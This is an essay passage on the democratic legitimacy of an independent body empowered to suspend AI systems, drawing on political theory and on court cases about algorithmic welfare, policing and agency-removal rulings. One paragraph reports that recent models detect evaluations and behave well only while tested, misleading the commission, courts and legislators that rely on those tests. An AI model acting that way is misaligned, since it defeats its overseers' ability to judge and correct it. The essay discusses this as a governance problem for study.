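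Specialist knowledge also cannot settle how much danger the public should bear, which is the question Waldron's citizen would ask. In the British nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate a plant's risk, but no measurement shows that the upper limit should be 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000.

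AI developers mostly avoid stating how much harm, at what probability, is acceptable. They commit instead to certain precautions once a model reaches a given capability level, and so far the companies have chosen that level themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score of zero for its process of setting a risk tolerance, after finding no evidence that the company had asked the public or regulators what level of risk was acceptable.

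*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) describes how the United States largely set safety thresholds in other industries, including those for nuclear systems during the Cold War, through deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a reason not to leave thresholds to industry. The tolerable level of harm depends on who bears it, since damage to infrastructure that a rich country could absorb might be a catastrophe for a poorer one. The paper also cites a survey in which 51% to 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. An independent commission would be a third party, but a survey of experts cannot settle whether experts should make this decision.

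A natural approach is for legislators to set the tolerable risk and specialists to judge whether a model exceeds it. This is sound but incomplete, because risk estimates for a new AI system may run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. A commission acting on such a range has to decide whether to risk suspending a safe system or allowing a dangerous one. Legislators could settle part of that choice too, for example by placing the burden of proof on the developer above a certain level of capability.

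The people who check the commission's work may lack the same knowledge. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, starts with central banks, where one check can be weak while the others still work. A central bank that explains itself poorly may still have to answer to a legislative committee, and politicians can still replace its leaders. These checks work because legislators and their staff economists can see for themselves whether inflation is on target. Rost argues that transparency, answerability and the power to punish would all weaken together if a superintelligent AI system held public authority, because each depends on overseers who can judge the system's performance.

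A human commission that halts AI systems is a much milder case, but part of the argument still applies. Suppose the commission clears a model based on its own tests, a court reviews the record of those tests, and a legislative committee questions the commissioners about them. If the model recognised the tests and behaved well only while they ran, all three bodies are wrong for the same reason. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. The commission's own tools may add to it. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) predicts that regulators of advanced AI will need AI systems themselves, and those systems could share the blind spots of the models they examine.

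Rost also rated six existing arrangements, from sentencing software to the voluntary commitments of AI companies, and found that the power to correct or halt a system held up better than the ability to justify decisions to the people they bind. Rost made the ratings alone, and six cases cannot show whether capable models or badly designed institutions caused the weaknesses. The pattern still makes sense, because a commission could halt a model without understanding it, but might then have trouble explaining its decision. It could say that it was unable to rule out a disaster, but that reason would apply to almost any sufficiently capable model.

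Evidence from different sources would help. Hospitals and banks could report incidents directly to the legislature, and a second team of testers could work for the court or the committee. Caputo thinks AI tools could let judges and legislators query a large technical record at low cost. These tools would be a real check only if they did not come from the company under examination.

### Blind deference

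Even a commission that has its facts right may ask too much of the people it governs. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Cristina Lafont (2020) objects to institutions that require citizens to defer blindly, that is, with no reason to expect an official to decide as they would if they had the relevant information and thought the matter through. A voter who picks candidates by tossing a coin defers blindly in this sense.

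Deference to experts is blind when a citizen has no reason to think they would reject what she would reject. Somebody who knows no chemistry can still sensibly rely on a food laboratory if she has such a reason. One reply to Lafont, in *Two Challenges for Participatory Deliberative Democracy*, is that deference to technical experts is never blind, because a citizen can give the good reason that they know more. But this shows only that she chose her experts thoughtfully. A specialist in climate engineering may be right about the chemistry and still accept risks that she would refuse.

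Lafont also argues that citizens do not keep control merely because they can take the power back. People who let a dictator make every decision do not live in a democracy just because they may revoke the arrangement later. The usual defence of an independent commission, such as one that can suspend AI systems, is that the legislature could abolish it. On Lafont's view, that power does little for citizens who cannot predict the commission's decisions in the meantime.

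A citizen can better predict what the commission will do if its mandate is specific. If it must halt any model that gives amateurs substantial help in making a pathogen, she knows what to expect and can ask her representative to change the rule. If it may halt any model "in the public interest", she is close to Lafont's coin-tossing voter. Giving the decision to a minister does not solve this problem, because a citizen whose party lost the election may have no better reason to think the minister shares her values than to think the commission does. Lafont also criticizes deference to majorities as blind.

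Lafont does, however, defend a role for courts, arguing in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy* that judicial review is valuable because it forces a majority to debate a complaint it would otherwise ignore. A suspension body could do something similar if people harmed by a system could petition it, and if its order sent the question back to the legislature with reasons. Lafont's exchange with critics also raises the problem of companies using such rights for their own ends. In AI cases, the best-funded petitioner would often be a developer, perhaps asking the body to suspend a rival's system.

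### Protecting elections and minorities

In *Democracy and Distrust* (1980), the American legal scholar John Hart Ely argued that courts should stay out of most disputes about values and intervene when the democratic process itself is not working. This justification for judicial power does not depend on judges being wiser than legislators. Ely's idea comes from a footnote in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), in which Justice Harlan Stone suggested that judges should look more closely at laws that restrict the political processes people use to repeal bad laws, and at laws that reflect prejudice against minorities whom those processes serve poorly.

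The argument for independence is strongest for AI systems that could distort an election. Suppose a chatbot gives voters in some districts the wrong polling day, and the errors happen to help the governing party. A minister from that party has an interest in leaving the chatbot alone. If the errors helped the opposition, the minister would have an interest in suspending it more broadly than necessary. A long time horizon and good advisers would not remove this conflict of interest, so it is a reason to give the suspension power to an independent body, not just a reason for the power to exist.

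The objection is that commissioners who halt a chatbot two weeks before a vote also affect the vote, and voters cannot appeal to anybody they elected. The problem would be much worse if the commissioners judged whether political claims are misleading. A legislature could limit them to matters such as voting dates, places and eligibility, where there is a plain factual standard.

Sentencing software illustrates the concern for minorities. Courts in several American states have used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Rost recounts that the news organisation ProPublica found the program wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Defendants cannot inspect the program, and most voters will never receive a COMPAS score, so they have little reason to base their vote on it. Ely did not expect ordinary politics to correct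 this sort of burden.

But the maker of COMPAS replied that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants. Statisticians later showed that when reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect score generally cannot meet both standards. A commission would have to choose between two ideas of fairness, the kind of choice Ely wanted to keep away from judges. It would also be halting a tool that public authorities had chosen to use, so the countermajoritarian objection would be at its strongest. The commission has a better claim to legitimacy if the legislature has named the standard of fairness and the commission only checks whether the tool meets it.

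Ely's reasoning can be stretched to cover irreversible harm, but the fit is weaker. Stone's footnote relies on people being able to repeal a bad law later. A future majority cannot bring back people who died in an epidemic, so there is some reason to preserve its chance to decide. An objector can answer that delay is also irreversible for a patient who dies before a new drug arrives. Incumbents also have no personal stake in an epidemic going badly, whereas they can have one in an unfair election. The problem with incumbents here is their short time horizon, which is Majone's argument.

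### Arbitrary power, impartiality and equal votes

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives a different reason to worry about who can suspend AI systems. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that a person is free only if nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in her life at will. A servant with a kind master is therefore not free, even if the master never interferes, because he could start at any time.

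A developer that can change or withdraw a model on which people depend has some of this power. So does a minister who can halt one company's model and spare another's without giving reasons. An independent commission may be better than either if the law limits its grounds for action and the people affected can challenge its decisions. Without those limits, it would hold the same kind of unchecked power. Pettit's standard therefore favours a constrained body over an unconstrained one, whether that body is a commission or a minister. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, reaches similar requirements from the study of what people actually accept as rightful: recognisable public authorship of the rules, reasons that ordinary people can follow, and impartial review.

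The French historian Pierre Rosanvallon comes closer to defending independence itself. His *Democratic Legitimacy*, published in English in 2011, observes that elected governments are chosen by some of the people but claim to act for all of them. An independent authority can represent the whole people in a different way, because no party or interest controls it. Its members have to show their impartiality in case after case, because appointment alone does not establish it. They might do so by holding the government's favourite supplier to the same test as its competitors.

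Impartial experts may be hard to find in AI. Many people who understand the most capable models have worked for the companies that make them, and others have campaigned to stop those companies. A commission could balance the two groups, but that is not quite the impartiality Rosanvallon had in mind. It is also unclear what commissioners should be impartial between. An umpire can be impartial by applying existing rules, but nobody can be impartial in the same way about whether faster medical research is worth a greater risk of cyberattacks.

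Richard Bellamy, a British political theorist, makes this objection on grounds of equality. *Political Constitutionalism* (2007) shares Pettit's aim of preventing domination but relies on elections and party competition to achieve it. Like Waldron, Bellamy thinks equal votes are the fair way to settle reasonable disagreements about rights, and adds that competition forces parties to seek support from people unlike their own members. Moving a decision to a court or commission gives more influence to those who can get a hearing there. An AI commission's proceedings would be technical and expensive to follow. A developer could send a team to every hearing, while a nurse whose hospital relied on the model might never learn that one had taken place.

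Supporters of a commission can reply that lobbyists also reach ministers, and that citizens still have equal votes over the mandate because they elect the legislators who write it. This reply is good where legislation is easy to change, as in Britain, but weaker in the United States, where laws are hard to pass and then hard to repeal, as Tucker (2018) notes in *Unelected Power*. Tucker supports independence for some bodies but shares part of Bellamy's concern. Voters can dismiss a failed elected government without losing faith in the system, but they cannot dismiss commissioners, so a failure by commissioners may slowly damage trust in government as a whole.

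### Tucker's conditions

Tucker would allow delegation to fully independent bodies only when a task meets seven conditions, and only after wide public debate. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate*, which reprints the conditions, treats them as both necessary and sufficient. Tucker developed them mainly for central banks, but they apply to an AI suspension body with little adjustment.

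1. The legislature can specify the goal. "Prevent AI catastrophes" is too vague, because a quiet year would not show whether the commission had done well or been lucky. A limit on the risk of a named harm, such as an attack that kills more than a stated number of people, comes closer. Legislators would have to agree on the limit.

2. Society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost. Tucker contrasts financial stability, which hardly anybody opposes, with environmental policy, on which Americans are divided. Preventing an AI-assisted epidemic resembles financial stability. The speed at which AI may replace workers resembles environmental policy.

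3. There is a problem of keeping to a settled policy. The time-horizon example suggests that there is, for cases in which the government and the commission agree about the size of the risk.

4. The tools should work, and a community of experts outside the body should be able to judge them. Almost all the experts in the survey cited above thought an immediate halt technically feasible. A halt does little, however, about weights that strangers have already copied or models made abroad. Outside experts exist, though many depend on the developers for work or for access to models.

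5. The body will not make big choices about distribution or values, or shift the balance of political power. Halting one model for two weeks mostly moves money between companies. Halting a country's most capable models for a year could affect wages, medical research and military strength, and Tucker's condition would leave that decision to elected politicians.

6. The legislature is able to oversee the body. Tucker complains that bank supervisors cannot publish what they know about a bank, so legislators learn how good the supervision was only after a bank fails. AI testers have a similar problem, because a detailed account of how a model helps to build a weapon might help somebody build one. Closed hearings would be a partial solution if legislators had technical staff of their own.

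7. Society can reward the officials with esteem. Tucker expects independent officials to keep to their mandate partly because they care about a reputation for doing so. Judges and central bankers enjoy some prestige, and an AI commissioner would have to build it up while the companies offered staff higher salaries.

A commission that could order only short halts, and only for a few kinds of mass harm, could plausibly meet most of these conditions, although it is doubtful that the legislature could oversee it effectively. A general AI regulator that also dealt with bias, employment and copyright could not plausibly meet most of them. It would resemble the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Tucker considers an example of excessive delegation because its aims were vague and conflicting and a single official set its policy.

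When it is unclear whether a task meets the conditions for delegation, Tucker's scheme favours keeping the power under political control. This is because a government that keeps a task it could properly have delegated loses only some of the benefit of delegation, while delegating a task that cannot meet the conditions creates a legitimacy problem that redesigning the body will not fix.

Tucker also sets rules for how an independent body should behave in a disaster, and these may matter more for AI than for banking. The body should try to consult key elected representatives before taking a step that its legal powers permit but that legislators never contemplated. Only the legislature, or the elected executive acting under powers the legislature has granted, should extend the body's powers. Central banks rarely face the need for such unforeseen steps, but an AI commission might face it whenever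 a new model could do something that nobody had considered when the law passed. If commissioners had to consult politicians each time, they would lose much of the independence that was meant to make their threat to halt a model credible.

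## How the power compares with judicial review

Most democracies let unelected judges overrule elected politicians. A supporter of an independent suspension body can therefore argue that suspending an AI system should need no more justification than striking down a law. Whether this argument holds depends on the kind of judicial review.

In constitutional review, a court sets aside a law, or refuses to apply it, because it conflicts with the constitution. In administrative review, a court checks that an official's decision was lawful and reasoned. For example, a judge may tell a council to reconsider a planning refusal because the council gave no reasons. Bickel's and Waldron's objections concern constitutional review.

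A suspension body makes a first decision about an AI system, so it does neither kind of review, though a court may later review its decision. The table compares it with both kinds. The last column describes a hypothetical independent body that an ordinary statute has set up to stop AI systems. Most of that column would also apply to a minister with the same power, as under the FRONTIER Act.

| | Constitutional review | Administrative review | Independent suspension body |
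|---|---|---|---|
| What it sets aside | A law or part of one | An official's decision or rule | The release or use of a system |
| Who starts the case | A claimant, another court or, in some countries, politicians | Somebody whom the decision affects | The body itself, with or without a complaint |
| Question | Does the law allow violations of rights? | Was the decision lawful and reasoned? | How much harm is the system likely to do? |
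| Standard of proof | The government must usually justify a serious interference with rights | The official's record must support the decision | Whatever the statute sets |
| Remedies | Void the law, refuse to apply it, or keep it for a time with limits | Cancel the decision or send it back | Slow, restrict or stop the system, or attach conditions |
| Reasons | Published judgment | Published judgment | Whatever the statute requires, with some details secret |
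| Reversibility | Lasts until a new law or a new ruling | The official can decide again on better grounds | Ends when the order expires or the danger passes |
| How the legislature can answer | Pass a law that respects the ruling, or amend the constitution | Change the statute | Permit the system, change the mandate or abolish the body |

### Two laws that judges set aside

The Dutch case against SyRI, a welfare-fraud detection system, was in effect constitutional review. The Dutch constitution forbids judges to test Acts of Parliament against it, so they test them against treaties, which prevail over Dutch statutes. In this case the treaty provision was Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

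SyRI linked files from the tax office, municipalities and benefit agencies, and flagged people with a raised risk of fraud. The legislation allowed 17 categories of data, and The Hague District Court (2020) found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. Officials could keep a report on someone for two years without telling them. As far as the judges knew, the government had run five projects under the legislation and had used SyRI only in districts it had labelled problem areas.

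The judges gave the government considerable leeway, accepting that welfare fraud cost between half a billion and one billion euros and that fighting it was a pressing social need. But the government would not disclose the risk model, arguing that citizens would change their behaviour to avoid detection. It said that the software was a simple decision tree, which the judges could not check. They assumed in the government's favour that it was not then using deep learning, but noted that the legislation would have allowed it. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a government has to justify an intrusion into private life, so the secrecy counted against it. According to The Hague District Court's public summary, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, a state that introduces new technology also has a special responsibility to balance its benefits against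 the intrusion.

The remedy was narrow. Two sets of provisions lost their binding effect for the claimants and the people they represented. The judges rejected every other claim, including requests to disclose the risk models and destroy the data. Privacy First, one of the claimants, describes the ruling as requiring the government to stop using SyRI immediately, but the judgment contains no such order. In practice the order was not needed, because the government did not appeal and several municipalities, including Rotterdam, had already stopped using it in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

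Three years later, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on police software. Police in Hesse were using hessenDATA, a version of the American company Palantir's Gotham program, thousands of times a year to link databases that had been separate. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had never used it. The court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that both laws violated the right to informational self-determination, a person's right to control the use of data about her. The judges thought automated analysis suitable and necessary for preventing serious crime, but they objected that the laws put almost no limit on the data or the methods, so police could build a comprehensive profile of an innocent person with one click. They held that such a severe intrusion requires an identifiable danger to something as important as life, limb or liberty.

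Hamburg's law was void immediately. Hesse's stayed in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest, because its police depended on it, but under temporary conditions written by the judges. Officers needed specific facts pointing to a particularly serious crime, had to justify each search in writing, and could not use data from bugged homes or undercover investigators. This is close to the conditional orders the FRONTIER Act would allow, except that judges attached the conditions to a law.

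The ruling set off a wave of new German state and federal laws on police data analysis, and two of the new provisions already face constitutional complaints (Bäuerle, *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, 2026). Singelnstein challenged Hesse's rewritten law in June 2024 on behalf of six people (*Verfassungsbeschwerde*, 2024). In April 2026 the German civil-rights organisation GFF objected that draft security laws would again let the authorities use private tools such as Gotham (GFF, 2026). Police in Hesse still use hessenDATA every day (WNOZ, *Debatte über Polizei-Software «Hessendata» wieder im Fokus*, 2026). The Palantir licence is due to lapse in 2027, and the head of the state's police union expects an extension.

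The German ruling struck down a law, but the software kept running under a new one. A suspension order stops the software and leaves the law in place. It therefore intrudes less on a legislature than constitutional review does, as long as the legislature did not require that particular system. It may intrude more on the police, who lose the tool itself.

The German case also suggests that courts, like regulators, sometimes deal with future risks. Hamburg's police had never used their power, so the judges had no past violation there to assess. They held that they had to consider everything the law permitted, even where the technology did not yet exist. But they could find out what the law permitted by reading it, whereas a suspension body has to test a model to find out what it can do, and the tests may be wrong.

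### Rules and decisions made by officials

A South African case from 2025 shows how slowly courts can stop a system that pays people's living costs. In 2020 the government introduced a monthly grant, now 370 rand (about 23 US dollars), for people with no income. It later accepted applications only online and checked incomes automatically against bank accounts and government databases. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, according to Gaffley's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*. Daily Maverick's *A peak behind South Africa’s digitalised grants system* (2026) describes how Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, lost the grant in January 2023 after the bank check counted a 1,000 rand contribution to her mother's burial as income.

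On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria declared the bank checks unconstitutional, found it unlawful to accept applications only online, and ordered the government to raise the grant to 624 rand. The judge relied on the constitutional guarantee of access to social assistance. But the rules at issue were regulations made by the executive, not an Act of Parliament, so the ruling is closer to administrative review than the Dutch and German rulings are, and less open to Bickel's complaint. It is open to a separate objection, because it orders the government to spend more public money.

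The government appealed three weeks later, which suspended the ruling. The grants agency then contracted six banks to carry out means tests until July 2027. When the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case in August 2026, the claimants said that 33% of database exclusions were mistaken and that officials rejected 99% of appeals (Roberts, 2026, *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*). The court had not ruled by late November. The government has put off a policy on permanent income support until the court rules (allAfrica, *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*).

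An independent body with a suspension power could have stopped the bank checks in a day. But about eight million people now receive the grant, and if the agency had no other way of checking applications, some of them might have gone unpaid. Twala could order the government to accept applications in person. A body that can only stop systems cannot order a replacement, so quickly halting a system that runs a public service may hurt the people the body is meant to protect. The German judges avoided this problem by leaving Hesse's law in force with conditions.

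In August 2026 a US judge, Rita Lin, ruled against a government ban on the AI company Anthropic. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Judge Lin found that officials had not adequately justified the ban and had wanted to make an example of a critic, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Wins Court Challenge To US Supply-Chain Risk Label*. Her order left the department free to choose other suppliers by lawful means. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Judge Lin could decide whether the officials had good reasons without deciding whether the models were safe, whereas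 a suspension body would have to decide whether they were safe first.

### Starting a case and proving it

Courts act only after somebody sues, and the ruling on Hesse's 2018 law did not come until 2023. People whom SyRI flagged often did not know it, so campaigning organisations had to bring the case. A suspension body could open an inquiry the day after an accident, or before one. This matters most when nobody is in a position to sue, as with a model that might help someone start an epidemic next year, because the future victims do not know who they are.

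An independent body's freedom to choose its targets makes it easier to suspect of favoritism than a court. A judge can tell a losing party that the claimant chose the target, but a body that suspends a company's model made that choice itself, and the company will ask why a rival's model is still running. The body can also decline to act without giving reasons, whereas a court must explain why it turns a claimant away. A statute could reduce both problems by requiring the body to answer formal complaints and publish how it chooses systems for testing.

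The power also differs from judicial review in what must be proved. SyRI's opponents won in court without proving that the system was biased. The judges found a risk that it linked fraud to low income or an immigrant background, and said that nobody could verify whether the government had dealt with this risk. That reasoning works against a government because a government has to justify interfering with rights. A private developer has no such duty until a statute creates one. If legislators want an independent body to be able to suspend a model because its developer refuses to let testers examine it, they must write that power into the statute. The suspension would then be based on the refusal, not on evidence of danger.

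Judges have worked out how strong a reason the state needs before acting against a possible harm. The German court required stronger reasons for more intrusive measures. The most severe need both a very important interest and an identifiable danger, while milder ones require less of either. The case concerned police searches, but legislators could apply the same scale to suspension orders. A body might be allowed to slow a model down on fairly weak evidence but need much stronger evidence to shut it off, since a shutdown also harms the people who rely on it.

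Courts routinely give reasons, and their published judgments show the losing party why it lost. Agencies in the United States also give reasons, but doing so has become a burden. Caputo describes a recent change to the American limit on fine-particle pollution, which took three years, drew 700,000 comments and needed a 200-page preamble to alter one number. Judges reviewing this work mostly ask whether it is plausible, not whether it is right. Caputo recalls that Justice John Paul Stevens, when confused by a technical case, said "I go with the agency".

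A suspension body could not spend three years writing a preamble to explain its decision, and it would have to keep some of its evidence secret. Caputo distinguishes understanding why officials made a decision from knowing which official is responsible for it. A suspension body can always show who is responsible by having named commissioners sign each order and record their dissents, as judges do in many countries. Its explanation of the decision may have to be incomplete for a while.

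### Katyal's proposal

In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal (2022) argues that oversight of AI should include a form of judicial review. She starts from Ely's view that judges should step in when ordinary politics fails minorities, and says AI systems can fail them in a similar way. These systems learn from past records, in which some groups hardly appear and others appear too often. In Pennsylvania, for example, a tool for screening families in the child-welfare system used data that overrepresented Black families because people reported them more often. Private companies design many of the systems that governments use and protect them as trade secrets, so a person may never learn that a biased score decided her case.

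Katyal's two main court cases are about secrecy. A woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities could no longer stay in the family home after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm and her Medicaid budget was cut from $130,000 to $72,000. The court found that the contractor had neither disclosed the factors behind the figure nor explained it in her case. In Houston, teachers challenged software that scored their performance and led to twelve dismissals. Experts who saw the source code said that the teachers could not meaningfully check their own scores. The judge accepted that this raised a serious problem of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, and the case settled a few months later. Both cases concerned what officials and their contractors did, and neither court struck down legislation, so they support administrative review more than anything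 like a constitutional court for AI.

Katyal argues from these cases that whoever reviews a decision should be separate from the system that makes it, as courts are separate from legislatures. Where the law gives people too few grounds to sue, she would set up "independent, quasi-judicial bodies" to do the reviewing. The argument is persuasive for systems that make decisions about individuals, because the reviewer can examine a particular person, decision and reason. Independent review would also meet a practical need, since few people who lose a benefit can afford experts to read source code.

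One of Katyal's models of separation is weak, however. EU data protection law requires an organisation to assess the risks of certain data processing before it starts, and Katyal likens that organisation, the "controller", to a judge. But the controller decides to process the data, so it is judging its own plan. The Dutch government relied on such an assessment to defend SyRI, but it did not persuade the judges, because it predated the current EU rules and nobody had repeated it for each project. They also faulted the lack of independent review before the minister approved a project, since the advisory group consisted of bodies that themselves wanted to catch fraud.

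Katyal's essay does not say who would sit on the new bodies or who would appoint them. The reviewers would "recommend against" a harmful measure, which is much weaker than the power to stop a system. Legislators would have to impose duties on private companies, because the constitutional guarantees that Katyal invokes mostly bind the government. The cases all come from before ChatGPT, when the typical worry was how a system scored one person. A model that can attack computer networks threatens everybody at once, so a reviewer would have no particular minority to represent.

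### Between court and agency

Some democracies have institutions that are neither courts nor ordinary agencies, such as electoral commissions, auditors and anti-corruption agencies. In *The New Fourth Branch* (2021), the American constitutional scholar Mark Tushnet calls them a fourth branch of government. He justifies them on the grounds that politicians have a conflict of interest in some matters. A governing party should not run the election that might remove it or audit its own spending. Courts are too slow and too dependent on lawsuits to do this work. South Africa's constitution gives a chapter to such bodies.

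Tarunabh Khaitan, another constitutional scholar, calls them guarantor institutions in a 2021 article of that name. On Khaitan's account, each one protects a particular constitutional norm that powerful people have reason to break, and needs independence, expertise and accountability to do so. Khaitan's definition is narrower in that it covers only bodies that protect a constitutional norm.

An AI suspension body would fit Tushnet's reasoning best when the government itself uses the system. SyRI is a good example because the people who checked the projects came from the same organisations that wanted to find the fraud. An election chatbot that gives the wrong polling day is another. The conflict of interest is harder to find when a private company sells an AI model to other private companies. A minister may well be too friendly to a developer, but ministers can also be too friendly to banks,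 and most countries handle that with ordinary regulators.

Khaitan's requirement is harder to meet. No constitution contains a norm about training runs, and a general right to life is too broad to determine which models a commission should stop. By contrast, EU law makes the protection of personal data a fundamental right, so the independent Italian authority that issued the ChatGPT order is already close to a guarantor institution. A commission that dealt with catastrophic risk under an ordinary statute would be an unusually independent agency rather than a guarantor institution.

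The powers of auditors and anti-corruption agencies do not closely match a power to suspend AI systems either. Auditors mostly report, and anti-corruption agencies often need a prosecutor or a court to act on what they find. Some bodies can issue binding orders. In 2016 South Africa's Constitutional Court held that President Jacob Zuma had to comply with an order from the Public Protector, the country's ombudsman, to repay some of the public money spent on his private home, because no court had set the order aside. But that order concerned one man's debt, while an order to halt a model could affect millions of customers on the same day.

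Putting an AI commission into the constitution would bring it closer to Khaitan's model, but entrenching it seems unwise when the technology changes every few months. The case for entrenchment is stronger for a small body that supervises only the government's own systems, because the government is the party most likely to want the law changed. An existing electoral commission could also oversee AI systems that misinform voters about polling dates, which would not require a new institution.

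### Easier to overrule, quicker to act

The power of an ordinary statutory body looks fairly modest next to constitutional review. A speaker at a hearing in the Hessischer Landtag (2025), the parliament of Hesse, counted 34 constitutional rulings since 1999 on the data powers of the security authorities, and said that several laws, including one on number-plate readers, had failed review again after legislators amended them. If an ordinary statutory body suspends an AI system, the legislature can settle the matter by passing an Act that permits the system, unless the Act breaches higher law.

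The legislature's power to overrule a suspension order depends on how quickly it can act. The German judges gave Hesse more than seven months to write a new law and let the police carry on under limits in the meantime. A suspension order takes effect before the legislature can respond. If a commission halts a model for eight weeks, parliament may not be sitting, and by the time it votes, customers may have moved to a competitor and may not return even if the order is overruled. A body that can start cases itself could do this several times a year, which no constitutional court can.

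One way to limit the body's initiative is to let it start a case but leave the decision to a judge, as Anthropic's draft bill does with the Commerce Department. This makes the arrangement more like a court, but the judge would need to understand the tests, and an application takes time. Another way is to follow the German judges and delay when the order takes effect, so that a system stops in three months unless the legislature decides otherwise. That would suit a biased benefits system, where the agency also needs time to hire people to replace it. It would not suit a model that is already helping somebody break into a hospital's network. In such cases, the body would have to act before any elected politician could object.

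## Who appoints, directs and dismisses the body

Elected politicians can influence a body in advance even if it can halt an AI system before they have time to object. They choose its members, fund it and decide whether to keep those members. A law that makes a body independent usually limits this influence in five ways, each of which takes some control away from voters.

| Feature | What it guards against | What voters lose |
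|---|---|---|
| Shared or restricted appointment | A leader filling the body with loyalists | A clear answer to who chose a bad commissioner |
| Fixed, staggered terms | A new government replacing everybody at once | Quick change after an election |
| Removal protection | Dismissal for an unwelcome decision | A way to get rid of somebody honest but wrong |
| Freedom from instructions | A minister's phone call about one company | A minister who has to defend the decision |
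| Separate budget and pay | Politicians starving the body of money, or industry hiring away its staff | The yearly chance to ask what the money buys |

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had most of these features until June 2026. It has five seats, and no more than three commissioners may belong to one party. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and by statute the president could dismiss one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". A term ends about every 17 months, so a new president who waited for terms to end would appoint a third commissioner, and so a majority, roughly three to four years after taking office. That delay keeps merger policy steady, but an AI commission would face several generations of models in the same time.

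These rules cannot guarantee good appointments. In a concurring opinion in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch recounts that William Humphrey joined the FTC in 1925 after losing a Senate race. Humphrey had close connections with lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed. An AI commission would face the same conflict of interest with people who had worked for developers. Legislators could make commissioners sell their shares and stay out of the industry for some years after leaving office, but stricter rules would discourage people who understand the models from taking the job.

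A commissioner needs both protection from dismissal and freedom from instructions to be independent. If a minister can dismiss her but not instruct her, she will try to guess what the minister wants. Protection from dismissal alone secures her job, but she still has to follow the minister's instructions.

Politicians who can neither direct the body nor dismiss its members may still control its funding. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is funded by the Federal Reserve, outside the annual budget, but Congress cut the cap on that funding by almost half in 2025. A levy on AI developers would avoid the yearly budget fight, though the body's income might fall whenever it suspended a large developer's model. Pay matters more for AI than for most regulation because the people who can test a frontier model can earn far more by building one.

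### One president to blame

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of the statutory grounds for dismissal and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that William Humphrey's estate had won after President Franklin Roosevelt fired him.

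Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, who needs officers to exercise it on his behalf. If he cannot dismiss them, they can use his power against his wishes, and voters cannot fairly hold him responsible for the result. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that a divided executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". With one person in charge, Roberts wrote, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire" when things go badly. He also argued that independent commissioners do not escape politics, because officials who do not depend on the president tend to depend more on Congress.

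This arrangement gives Waldron's citizen a better answer than a commission could. If she asks why the Secretary of Commerce may switch off her chatbot, she can be told that the Secretary serves a president whom she could vote for or against. But that answer depends on her being able to punish the president for this decision, when she has one vote to cover AI, taxes and everything else, and a president in a second term cannot stand again.

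The ruling almost certainly covers a federal commission with a suspension power. Roberts wrote that an agency carrying out Congress's mandate against private parties exercises executive power, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it", and an order to halt a company's model fits that description. He left room for independent bodies that only assist Congress, for example by investigating and reporting to it. So Congress could probably create a protected office to test models and publish its findings, but an order to suspend one would have to come from a judge or from someone the president can dismiss.

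Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, did not deny that accountability to the president matters, but argued that it competes with stability, expertise and impartiality, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had struck the balance themselves over about 140 years. Presidents could also exert control by naming the FTC's chair, influencing its budget and dismissing a commissioner for misconduct, and the agency's priorities did shift from one administration to the next. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) quotes an NPR interview in which Slaughter had argued that independence lets commissioners decide "on the merits, about the facts".

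Sotomayor's most useful point for designing an AI commission is that the other safeguards weaken once commissioners lose protection from removal. A president can get around a party-balance rule by firing every commissioner from the other party, and can end any fixed term early. The FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans, when the justices ruled.

Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but worried about the result. Congress had given these agencies power to write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it expected them to be independent, and the president now controls those powers. A company that has fallen out of favour might survive one hostile agency, but several acting together would be harder to resist. Congress could take the powers back only by passing a law that the president would want to veto. An AI developer whose model the Commerce Department could halt would be similarly exposed,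 since it also needs government contracts, merger approvals and permission to export.

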